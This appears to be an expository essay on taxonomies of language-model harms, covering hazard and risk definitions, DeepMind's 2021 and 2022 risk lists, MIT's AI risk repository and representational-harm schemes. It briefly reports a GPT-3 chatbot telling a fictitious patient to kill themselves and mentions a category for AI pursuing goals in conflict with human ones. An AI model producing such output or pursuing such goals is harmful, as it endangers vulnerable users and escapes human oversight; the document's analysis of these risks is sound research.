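# Harm taxonomies as tools for anticipating the social and epistemic effects of language models

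## What a harm taxonomy is and what it could predict

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can answer questions, hold a conversation, translate and write, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A harm taxonomy is a published classification of the kinds of harm a technology may cause. Taxonomies for language models usually include discrimination, false information, leaks of private data and users' overreliance on the system. Developers, regulators and researchers use them to decide what to look for before and after a system's public release.

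A taxonomy groups individual items under broader headings, often in a hierarchy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an early safety test for chatbots, gives the example of a model that provides unsafe advice, a single item that belongs with similar ones under a wider heading. *AILuminate* (2025) presents the finished version of that test, which has twelve headings, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy and specialised advice. There are many rival schemes. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks.

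### Hazard, risk and harm

The words "hazard", "harm" and "risk" recur in these lists and mean different things. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is an actual setback to the interests of people, groups or institutions. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definitions of hazard and risk from safety engineering, where they have long been standard. A model that states falsehoods fluently is a hazard. A patient who believes one of the falsehoods and stops taking a drug she needs may suffer harm. The risk depends on how likely that is and how ill she would become. *Name it to tame it*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a greater risk where many people live nearby, even though the plant is the same.

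*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) works through an example in which the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates the severity "critical" (injury to several people or consequential errors for many) and the likelihood "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten). These ratings are illustrative and not based on measurement. The example still shows how much a risk statement adds to the name of a hazard, and how imprecise it can remain, since the top of the likelihood range is a hundred times the bottom.

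Writers on AI often confuse risks, harms and hazards. In *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe is a hazard, because it injures nobody until something else goes wrong. They also object that a Google DeepMind paper on language models treats "risk" and "harm" as the same thing, and that the first International AI Safety Report cited a taxonomy of harms as one of hazards. Pownall founded AIAAIC, the group behind the miscited taxonomy, so he has a stake in the complaint, but the distinction is real. However, the piece defines risks as negative impacts that will occur, which leaves out likelihood.

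What a taxonomy can predict matters even to someone who only wants to use it as a list, such as a company choosing a chatbot by its grade on the AILuminate test. The test sends a model single prompts, checks whether each response breaks the rules for its category, and converts the results into a grade from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* states that its taxonomy was not made for assessing the risk of actual harm. Each full prompt set contains 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve categories, regardless of what real users ask about most, and the test does not cover hazards that emerge only over a long conversation. A good grade is evidence that the model seldom produces hazardous text under these conditions. A buyer who takes it to mean low risk is making unstated assumptions about how many people will encounter each hazard and how badly it will hurt them.

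Another problem, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), is that most taxonomies conflate risks with their manifestations and causes. Under its definitions, systematically worse outcomes for a protected group would be a risk, a service that works less well for that group would be a manifestation, and unrepresentative training data would be a possible cause. A flat list does not distinguish the three, but an evaluator needs the risk to know which outcome to measure, the manifestation to know where to probe, and the cause to know what repair to recommend.

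### Where the categories come from

The most common way to build a harm taxonomy is to read the literature and apply expert judgment. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's much-cited list came from a literature review. Authors who use this method can name a harm before anybody has suffered it, but they tend to find what earlier authors have already written about. The MIT database is an extreme case because it consists entirely of entries from 74 other lists. It therefore omits any harm that all of those lists missed, and some harms may appear in many of them because authors copied earlier lists.

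A second approach starts from reported incidents. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) draws on more than 1,500 cases in AIAAIC's public repository. A working group of over 25 volunteers drafted categories, took comments from outside experts, and then tested the draft on entries from the repository. Where members classified the same case differently, the group revised its definitions. The resulting taxonomy has nine top-level categories and 69 subcategories. The group also consulted older taxonomies and human rights charters, but it deliberately kept to near-term and documented harms. The categories are therefore grounded in things that have happened, but they depend on what somebody noticed and reported, and Abercrombie and colleagues observe that companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures.

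Another approach is to ask the people who use the systems. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems about times when a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 usable accounts they derived 19 kinds of AI behaviour, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts. One participant had asked for the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and received distressing personal stories about patients. Another described a chatbot giving potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. The second account shows why the researchers recorded context separately, because the same diet plan might not harm most readers.

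Chandra and colleagues argue that lists drawn from literature or established theory are poorly suited to finding newer and subtler risks as the systems and their uses change. In *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024) make a similar argument based on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey's view that people feel a problem before they can state it. They argue that an inquiry that begins with fixed categories may therefore leave out concerns that do not yet have a name.

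Users' accounts have a selection problem. The Chandra survey recruited only people who had already had a bad experience, so the answers cannot show how common such experiences are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm collected by a support group, and treats them as early signals that do not measure prevalence or prove that chatbots were the cause. Reports also differ depending on who makes them. Loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognises that something is wrong with their thinking, was 38 percentage points more common in reports by relatives and other observers than in reports by the affected people themselves. That is roughly what one would expect of such a symptom, but it means that a list based only on first-hand accounts could miss it.

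### What a risk review does with a list

A risk review is a structured examination of what a system might do wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes taxonomies as a starting point, with reviewers using the categories to identify which risks are salient for a particular application. Reviewers then estimate the level of risk, for instance with standard tests, audits or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. They compare the result with a criterion for acceptable risk and choose countermeasures, such as restricting access or monitoring the system in use.

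So the list is useful early on, but most of the information needed for a decision has to come from later steps. Khlaaf criticizes catalogues such as DeepMind's 2021 list because they do not show how the harms apply to specific systems, what the consequences would be or how probable they are. Catalogues may not have been meant to provide this information, but people do treat them as foresight, and how good that foresight was depends on what we take a list to have predicted.

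### Six things a list might predict

Suppose a list contains the entry "overreliance on chatbots for medical advice". The phrase alone specifies very little. The table gives six predictions it could mean, with an invented statement for each.

| Question | What the authors would have to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm (coverage) | That harm of this sort will occur | Some people will come to harm by relying on chatbots for medical advice |
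| Mechanism | How the system's behaviour leads to the harm | Confident reassurance makes users put off seeing a doctor |
| Direction | Who suffers it | People without a regular doctor suffer more than others |
| Frequency | How common it is beside other harms | Delayed treatment is more common than overdose |
| Magnitude | How many people it affects, and how badly | Thousands of people a year each lose months of healthy life |
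| Timing | When it appears, and how long it takes to develop | Cases appear within two years of release, after months of use |

These six questions apply to each of the following cases. They are largely separate, so success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

Whether a taxonomy covers an incident depends heavily on how wide its categories are. "Harm to users" would cover nearly anything, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to look for. A match between an incident and a category therefore means less if many quite different incidents would also have matched. Prevention also depends on how the harm happens. If people delay treatment because a chatbot sounds sure of itself, a more accurate model may help less than one that expresses doubt. A taxonomy that names the right harm but assumes the wrong mechanism could lead people to work on the wrong fix.

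It is easy to describe a harm without specifying its direction, meaning which group it would disadvantage, and not notice the omission. Khlaaf's sample hazard refers to text that harms or benefits "different groups", so a tester would still have to decide which groups to compare and which of them to expect at a disadvantage. The same omission can occur whether the unfairness is in who gets a job or a loan or in how a group is portrayed.

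Predicting frequency here means ranking harms by how common they will be. Someone could correctly expect delayed treatment to be more common than overdoses without knowing how many cases of either there would be. Predicting magnitude takes more information, because it includes both the number of people harmed and the severity of the harm. The OECD explainer adds other aspects that a full description of harm should include, such as whether the damage can be reversed.

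Timing can mean the interval between a technology's release and the first cases of harm, or the interval between a person's first use and the injury. MIT's database sorts risks by whether they arise before or after deployment, which helps somewhat in predicting the first interval but not the second. Chandra and colleagues included time as a component of their survey, and participants described effects that lasted from a few days to a year or more.

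### From a category to an amount

For magnitude, a simple decomposition shows what is missing from a category name:

expected harm = people exposed × chance of harm for each × severity

The chance is the average probability that an exposed person suffers the harm over a stated period, such as a year. Severity is the average loss to a person who suffers it. The formula is the usual product of probability and severity, with the number of people made explicit. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, similarly defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm when exposed to a hazard.

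Two invented harms both belong under "false health information", and their severity is measured in days of healthy life lost. In the first, a chatbot misstates how often to take a mild painkiller. Over a year, 20,000 people see the error, and one in 1,000 of them falls ill and loses 5 days. In total, 20 people lose 100 days. In the second, the chatbot describes a warning sign of a serious disease as harmless. Two million people see this, and one in 10,000 of them is harmed by putting off treatment and loses 500 days. In total, 200 people lose 100,000 days.

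The second harm is a thousand times larger, although each exposed person is ten times less likely to suffer it. Counting cases alone would give a ratio of only ten to one. Both harms fit the heading equally well. The estimates are also sensitive to the chance of harm. If we knew only that this chance lay in Khlaaf's "occasional" band, that uncertainty alone could change the answer a hundredfold.

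The formula needs a common unit of severity, but the OECD explainer points out that psychological and reputational harm are hard to quantify. It also gives an average, so it does not distinguish an error that hurts a few people every week from one that hurts thousands on a single day, if the yearly totals match. And it handles harms to individuals better than harms to institutions. If false reports weaken trust in an election, adding up what each reader lost would probably miss most of the damage.

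## DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks and what was built on it

In 2021 DeepMind, the London AI company now called Google DeepMind, published a taxonomy of harms from language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, sorts 21 risks into six areas. By November 2025 the paper had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar, more than any other taxonomy that Slattery's team at MIT counted.

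A team of 23 people at DeepMind, three of whom also had university posts, began the list in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Much of their evidence therefore concerns OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3, along with older chatbots and voice assistants. They collected possible risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, computer science, and race and gender studies, from news stories and civil society reports, and from their own experience. DeepMind's announcement of the paper names three 2021 works that it built on, whose first authors were Bommasani, Bender and Patterson. The team wrote that the list still needed the views of outsiders, including the communities that the harms would affect.

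Each entry describes a problem, gives examples, and is labeled either "observed" or "anticipated". Entries in the first five areas also include a short exchange between a user and a model, usually invented. Observed risks are those the authors considered well documented and now in need of countermeasures and tests. Anticipated risks still need research to establish how likely they are and under what circumstances they would matter.

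| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information; material harm from false or poor information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal actions | None |
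| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Promoting stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use of them; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation |
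| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to benefits | More inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

Eleven entries have the first label and ten the second. The split probably had much to do with what researchers could test at the time. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could prompt it and count the stereotypes or errors in its output, but showing that criminals were using it would have required finding actual cases.

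The evidence for risks labelled "observed" often doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The entry on leading users to unethical or illegal actions cites a finding that GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions, but no user in that study did anything wrong. The entry on the environmental harm of running models relies on statements by Amazon and Nvidia that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing goes into running models, and the paper acknowledges that robust data is lacking. The entry on leaking private information has much better support. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a class-action lawsuit followed.

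The "observed" label therefore covers both harms and hazards, which matters for anyone scoring the list as a set of predictions. The ten anticipated entries are clearly forecasts, but an "observed" entry is also partly a forecast if people had only seen models produce bad text by 2021.

### One entry from start to finish

The entry on material harm from false information, for example, contains an invented exchange in which a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether this is dangerous. The model replies that the user is probably just hungover. According to a footnote, these are symptoms of an aneurysm and the person needs emergency services at once.

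The paper then describes how a false answer can hurt someone who acts on it, for instance by taking the wrong dose of a medicine or unknowingly breaking a law on drugs or weapons. This can happen even when the subject doesn't seem sensitive. A driver in a foreign country who has the traffic rules wrong, for example, may cause an accident. A true answer that leaves out a critical fact can also cause harm.

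For evidence, the paper cites a trial in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot replied, "I think you should." The paper labels this risk "observed", but because the patient was fictitious, the trial revealed a hazard and no harm. The entry also raises, but does not try to answer, the question of how accurate a model would have to be before anyone could responsibly release it.

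This entry covers two of the six questions in the previous section well. It names a kind of harm and describes how it happens, which is that a user believes a false or incomplete answer and acts on it. It does not identify who would suffer most, how common such cases would be compared with other harms, or how many people they would affect. The label is its only information about timing.

### Why likely text need not be true

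Weidinger and colleagues also explain why a model would give the false answer in the first place. Its prediction of the next words is a probability:

p(next words | preceding words)

A language model is trained to estimate the probability of a continuation given the preceding text, regardless of whether the resulting sentence is true. It can therefore do exactly what its training rewards and still produce a falsehood.

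Much of the training text is false. It contains novels, poems and jokes as well as honest mistakes and deliberate lies, and a model may draw on fiction when answering a question about science. Removing every false sentence would not prevent all errors. If the training text includes the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", a model that has learned this sentence pattern may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which neither sentence supports and which may well be false.

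Frequency is also a poor guide to truth. The words "pigs fly" may occur often in a body of text without being true, and "birds can fly" looks very much like "birds cannot fly". In one study the paper cites, two older models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably distinguish such pairs. In another, GPT-3 tended to answer with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. Whether a sentence is true can also depend on context that the training text does not capture. "Obama is president", for example, was true only for eight years.

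*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* concludes that making models larger will not eliminate their errors. This is a fairly modest claim, and the argument seems good enough to support it. However, the paper gives no error rate, and its argument applies most directly to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Further training or a connection to a search engine may reduce the errors a great deal, but we can't tell from the argument by how much.

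One of their claims does concern the size of the danger. They suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it more. Per 100 answers, the first model makes one error and the second makes 50. If the errors are equally serious, the better model does more harm only if people act on more than 50 times as many of its answers without checking them. That could happen, since few people would keep taking medical advice from a system that is wrong half the time. Small improvements may be the more realistic worry. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, but the benefit is gone if people then act on twice as many answers.

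### Points of origin

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" calls the stage at which a risk first arises its point of origin, which is meant to help identify what to fix. It discusses six: the choice of training data, how well the model resists revealing what it has memorised, the training process, the cost of computing, the intentions of users, and the accessibility of products that companies build on the model. Stereotypes and toxic language come largely from the data. False statements come from both the data and the training process, so cleaner data would only partly reduce them.

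Privacy shows why the distinction is useful, because two of the entries would look much the same to a victim. In one, a model repeats private details from its training text. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2 estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies of training text, and some of these contained personal information. Developers can address this harm at its origin by deleting such details before training. In the other entry, a model correctly guesses someone's religion or sexual orientation from what they write, using correlations learned from other people's data. Deleting that person's records would not prevent this, since the model may never have had them. A developer would have to stop the model from making such inferences or keep it out of products designed to make them.

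But even for leaks, "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" acknowledges that a risk's point of origin is only a partial guide to where to address it. Finding every private detail in text from the open web may be impractical, and so may differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single record can influence the model. Restricting who may use the model, and for what, comes much later in the process but may be easier. Reducing one risk on the list can also increase another. For example, tools that detect toxic language wrongly flag the writing of marginalised groups more often than other writing.

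I suspect this discussion is more useful than the six headings to somebody planning countermeasures. It gives a cause for each risk, and later evidence can contradict a claim about a cause.

### What the authors left out

The paper covers harm from operating language models. It mostly leaves out harm from making them, such as data labelers' working conditions, hardware supply chains and the environmental cost of training. It does not weigh benefits. It excludes models that combine language with images or robotics, and any risk that depends on capabilities it predicts will take several more years, including superintelligence. It also claims to exclude risks from specific applications, although one of its six areas covers chatbots, which are surely a specific application.

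Weidinger et al. call their list a snapshot and a starting point that would need updating. They thought it likely that they had missed risks that would become visible only with time.

These exclusions make it hard to score the list as a forecast, as an incident from 2023 shows. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) recounts how an AI-generated image spread on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. The 2021 list has a heading for false information but explicitly excludes images. If we score the list by its headings, the incident is a hit. If we score it by its stated scope, the incident is neither a hit nor a miss. In either case, a company that had used the list to decide what to test would have been no better prepared.

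### The 2022 version

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, revised the list. It kept the six areas but renamed some, changing "toxicity" to "hate speech", for example. The abstract, which co-author Kasirzadeh (2022) also posted to a philosophy of science archive, gives the number of risks as 21, but the version that Slattery's team adapted has 20. That version omits the entry on leading users to unethical or illegal actions, merges the two entries on correct inferences, and splits the entry on exploiting users' trust in two.

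Two labels also changed between the 2021 paper and the MIT team's table. Disinformation went from "anticipated" to "observed", as one would expect as evidence accumulates. Unequal access to benefits went from "observed" to "anticipated". It is hard to see how an observed problem could become merely anticipated, so either the standard of evidence had become stricter or somebody made a copying error. I would not read much into this change, but anyone counting how many "anticipated" risks came true should say which version they are using.

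### Three layers of testing

The 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues addressed a different shortcoming, which is that a heading such as "misinformation" does not specify what an evaluator should measure. It proposed measuring at three layers. Capability evaluation examines the system and its parts, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation examines the effects on people who use the system or see its outputs. Systemic impact evaluation examines the effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

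For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone is misled depends on who is reading, what they want the answer for and whether the product makes clear that a machine wrote it, so an evaluator has to study users. One set of experiments found that people believe false information more readily in a video than in text, which no test of the model's accuracy could have revealed. Whether public trust in the news then declines depends on other factors, such as whether there are fact-checkers and institutions that people regard as authoritative.

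The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in older industries could often test each part of a process separately and add up the results to assess the whole. This works badly where people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen without any single part failing. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* argues that AI systems are like this. Its layers are not meant as a sequence, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

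In terms of the formula in the previous section (people exposed × chance of harm × severity), capability tests mostly describe the hazard. For example, a capability test could supply the two error rates in the claim about the 99% accurate model, but only a study of users could show how many answers people act on without checking. User studies can also reveal direction, if a system serves some groups worse than others, and timing, if the researchers follow the same people for long enough. Effects too small to detect in one person's conversations may become noticeable only across a whole society.

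Weidinger and colleagues then looked at which layers researchers were testing. They gathered every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that someone had applied to a generative AI system. They classified each by type of harm, type of output and layer. Most were at the capability layer. Three-quarters concerned text, four evaluations concerned audio, and they found none for video. Tests were especially scarce for leaks of private or hazardous information, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

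Having many tests did not guarantee good coverage either. The survey found 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, but 60 of these dealt only with text, and 17% dealt with occupations and binary gender. Age, religion, disability and social class got far less attention. The survey relied on what a group of colleagues knew about, so the exact shares may be off. Missing categories are still informative, because if a risk has no evaluation, nobody can claim that a system has passed one.

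The scheme has remained in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck (2025)*, a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI, sets out the same layers and repeats the point that capability tests give early indications of harm but not sufficient evidence. This shows that the framework is still respected, but not whether evaluators have moved beyond the first layer.

### How the MIT team extended the list

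Slattery's team at MIT used the 2022 version as the first draft of its own classification. This technique, called best-fit framework synthesis, comes from reviews of medical research. Researchers start with an existing set of categories, try to fit their material into it, and change the set where the material does not fit.

1. It searched for existing taxonomies of AI risk and got 17,288 records. Two reviewers worked through them with software that learned from their choices and put the most promising records first, and they stopped after 7,945. The team read 91 documents in full and, together with those that it found through citations and experts, kept 43. Later recommendations added 31 more, for a total of 74.
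2. It copied out the risks in each document, as far as possible in the original wording.
3. It chose a starting framework. The DeepMind list and its relatives were among the most cited documents in the review, the categories were broad, and the authors had already revised them over several papers.
4. One researcher sorted a sample of 100 risks into the categories of the DeepMind list, looked for common themes among the risks that did not fit, and discussed changes with a colleague.
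5. The same researcher repeated this with another 100 risks and then with the remaining 577 that the database held at the time.

The first 100 risks showed that the draft was too narrow. The most common risks that did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The team added a seventh domain for the failures, as well as categories for security, competition between developers, and failures of governance. After the second sample, it reworded headings that applied only to systems that write text. After the third, it separated AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones from AI that has dangerous capabilities, because people can misuse such capabilities even when the system follows instructions. That made 23 subdomains. The 24th, for harm that arises when several AI systems interact, came later.

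| MIT domain | Share of sorted risks | Share of documents | Area in DeepMind's 2021 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% | Information hazards |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% | Misinformation harms |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% | Malicious uses |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | Human-computer interaction harms |
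| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% | Automation, access and environmental harms |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% | None |

The largest domain has no counterpart in DeepMind's list, partly because DeepMind deliberately left out distant capabilities, while some of the 74 documents are about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Still, a reader who treated the six areas as complete would have missed the subject that the other documents covered most.

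The percentages measure shares of entries in documents, not how often harms occur. Misinformation has only 5% of the entries, possibly because most authors give it one line. The team did not record likelihood or severity; the expert survey described in a later section was an attempt to estimate both. The sorting also has some weaknesses. One person classified each risk, with discussion where it seemed necessary, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. It left 219 of the 1,725 entries unsorted because they lacked detail or did not meet its definition of a risk.

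A deeper limitation is that the first draft influences the final result, as the team acknowledges. DeepMind's areas are mostly types of harm or misuse. If the researchers had started from a taxonomy based on who suffers, for example, the same entries might have ended up under quite different headings. To capture causes, they built a second classification, starting from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It records whether each risk is described as caused by a human or an AI system, as intentional or unintentional, and as occurring before or after deployment. In the entries, 42% of the risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, while 62% are placed after deployment and 13% before.

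### When lists agree

According to the same database, 63% of the documents mention unfair discrimination and 56% mention breaches of privacy. These risks may well be real and important, but the number of lists that include them is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

An observation supports a claim only if we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. Suppose someone writing a new taxonomy copies an entry from DeepMind's list without checking it. The entry would be there whether or not the risk was real, so its presence in the second list adds no evidence that it is.

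Some of the 74 documents borrow from one another. All three DeepMind papers described above are in the database as separate documents. The 2021 and 2022 papers each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains, and the 2023 paper covers 15. The 2023 paper's harm categories are an acknowledged synthesis of earlier taxonomies, including the 2021 one. The MIT team's search may have added to the overlap, because its methods, though sensible for finding relevant work, also tend to find work by people who read one another. Of the first 43 documents, the team found 13 by following citations to and from documents it already had, and another 9 through suggestions from experts, whom it had asked partly because they had written those documents.

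A formula from survey statistics gives a feeling for how much this could matter. If *n* sources are all correlated with one another to the same degree *r*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 74 lists, the result is about 16 if the correlation is 0.05 and less than 5 if it is 0.2. At 0.2, adding more lists could never raise it above 5. I made up both correlations to show that a modest amount of borrowing can remove most of the apparent support, and real lists would not all be equally related.

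A later author may check a borrowed entry and keep it because the evidence is good, in which case its reappearance is some evidence that the risk is real. Anyone could repeat the experiments that found stereotypes in GPT-3's output, but for a risk that had not yet occurred, a later author could assess only the reasoning, because there were no cases to look at. Agreement among lists is therefore likely to be least informative about the anticipated risks, where we most want independent opinions.

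Lists based on incidents or users' experiences, such as those by Abercrombie and colleagues (also among the 74) and by Chandra and colleagues, should help. If such a list includes the same category as a literature review, that is better evidence than agreement from another literature review would be. The evidence is still not fully independent if the people who made the list also looked at older taxonomies, as Abercrombie's group did.

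Some of the agreement may also be only verbal. Slattery's team points out that "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. After the team sorted such cases into separate categories, entries in the same category still differed about causes. In the subdomain for compromised privacy, 60% of the entries attribute the risk to an AI system and 26% to people. In the one for concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, 35% present the outcome as intentional and 33% as unintentional, and the rest leave the intent unclear. People who agree on the kind of harm would therefore not all try to prevent it in the same way.

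## Representational harms: naming the category and finding the direction

Most of the lists in the MIT database mention unfair discrimination, but it is harder to tell whether their authors predicted who it would harm.

Researchers usually divide unfair discrimination by AI into two kinds. A system causes an allocative (or allocational) harm when it distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans, unfairly. It causes a representational harm when it portrays a group as inferior or leaves the group out. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction in a 2017 conference paper, and Crawford presented it to a larger audience that year in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias".

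Gizmodo reported Crawford's examples of the two kinds of harm. A bank whose software repeatedly refuses mortgages to women would cause an allocative harm. When Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas, the harm was representational and did not depend on anyone losing a loan or a job. Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who saw such an advertisement while looking up an applicant might reject them. Crawford argued that linking Black people with crime was harmful even if no employer ever saw the advertisements.

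### What researchers meant by "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used the distinction to sort 146 papers about "bias" in language technology. It recorded which harms each paper gave as a reason for the work, and which harms the paper's methods could measure or reduce. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason, but only four proposed a method that dealt with it. Another 23 gave a vague reason or none.

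Many authors seem to have thought it obvious that bias was bad, and so did not explain whom it hurt or how. "Racial bias" could mean that a model's internal representations placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. It could also mean that software for detecting abuse rated tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. Fixing how a system represents Black people would not necessarily fix how it treats what they write, or vice versa. About a third of the papers had no apparent ethical concern, and many of these were about accuracy.

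In 16% of the papers, the authors named a representational harm alongside a more distant allocative one, usually that stereotypes in a language model would eventually distort résumé screening. Many used this possibility to justify their work without measuring it. It is still a prediction with a direction, because the people whom the stereotypes disparage should get fewer interviews.

### Three ways to divide the ground

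Later researchers divided representational harm into subtypes. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers image-tagging systems. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks about algorithms of all kinds. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) focuses on generated text.

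The table applies their definitions to six outputs. The first comes from *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023), a collection of AI-generated text with human ratings. A user had written that they didn't see why people say women should stay in the kitchen.

| Output | Katzman and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Corvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot replies that women are nurturing and that it is a domestic job | Stereotyping | Stereotyping | Stereotyping |
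| A tagging system labels Black people as gorillas | Demeaning | Demeaning | Demeaning |
| A tagging system does not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs | Erasing | Erasing | Erasing |
| A tagging system describes a march by suffragists as "people, walking, street" | Erasing | Alienating | Erasing |
| A classifier labels a non-binary person as a man | Denial of self-identification, a harm to an individual that can lead to representational harms | Denial of self-identification, a subtype of representational harm | An effect of assigning people to groups |
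| A classifier sorts everybody into two genders by appearance | Reifying, or treating social categories as natural and fixed | Reifying | An effect of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing |

The first three rows match closely because Shelby and colleagues deliberately took their subtypes from Katzman's work, so the match isn't independent agreement. The differences in the last three rows affect how harms are counted. Two testers could report different totals for erasure from the same outputs because only one of them has a separate category for alienation.

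Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy is the broadest. Its five categories are representational harm, allocative harm, quality-of-service harm (a product works worse for some groups), interpersonal harm such as harassment, and harm to social systems. They wrote it for practitioners who know little about the subject. Someone testing a hiring tool could use it to decide which outcomes to compare, such as who gets an interview or whose speech the software transcribes badly, but would have to look elsewhere for ways to measure them.

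Katzman and colleagues supply the measures, of which they describe five types. A tester can:

- look for tags, images or pairings that somebody has already identified as a problem;
- compare how often different groups receive a tag;
- compare the system's accuracy for different groups;
- change one detail of an image and see whether the tags change;
- inspect the model's internal workings.

All five methods can measure any of the four harms (reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing), so the choice of method doesn't show which harm a tester had in mind. The methods differ in what the tester has to assume about direction. A search for known problems will find only those someone has already listed. If a tester changes only one detail, a difference will show up whichever group it favours.

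### Harm as something a sentence does

Corvi and colleagues start from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in a 1962 book. Austin distinguished the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and their effects on the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, a request, and possibly the reason someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the harm as an effect of those acts, which further entrench an unjust social hierarchy. They do not think the software intends anything, and their account depends instead on how a human reader interprets the output.

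The scheme defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasing by what a sentence implies about similarity and difference. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike, as different from others, and as authentic members because they have some characteristic. Demeaning sets a group apart and disempowers it without treating the characteristic as a mark of authentic membership. Erasing ignores socially important differences, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. The scheme divides the three acts into 36 patterns: four for stereotyping, 20 for demeaning and 12 for erasing. One pattern is comparing people to animals, babies or objects, and another is denying that a group's persecution was serious.

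A tester can therefore check a single output against a list of fairly specific patterns. This check misses harms that are visible only across many outputs. For example, a model could make every doctor in its stories a man without producing one sentence that matches a pattern. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not look at distributions or differences in performance.

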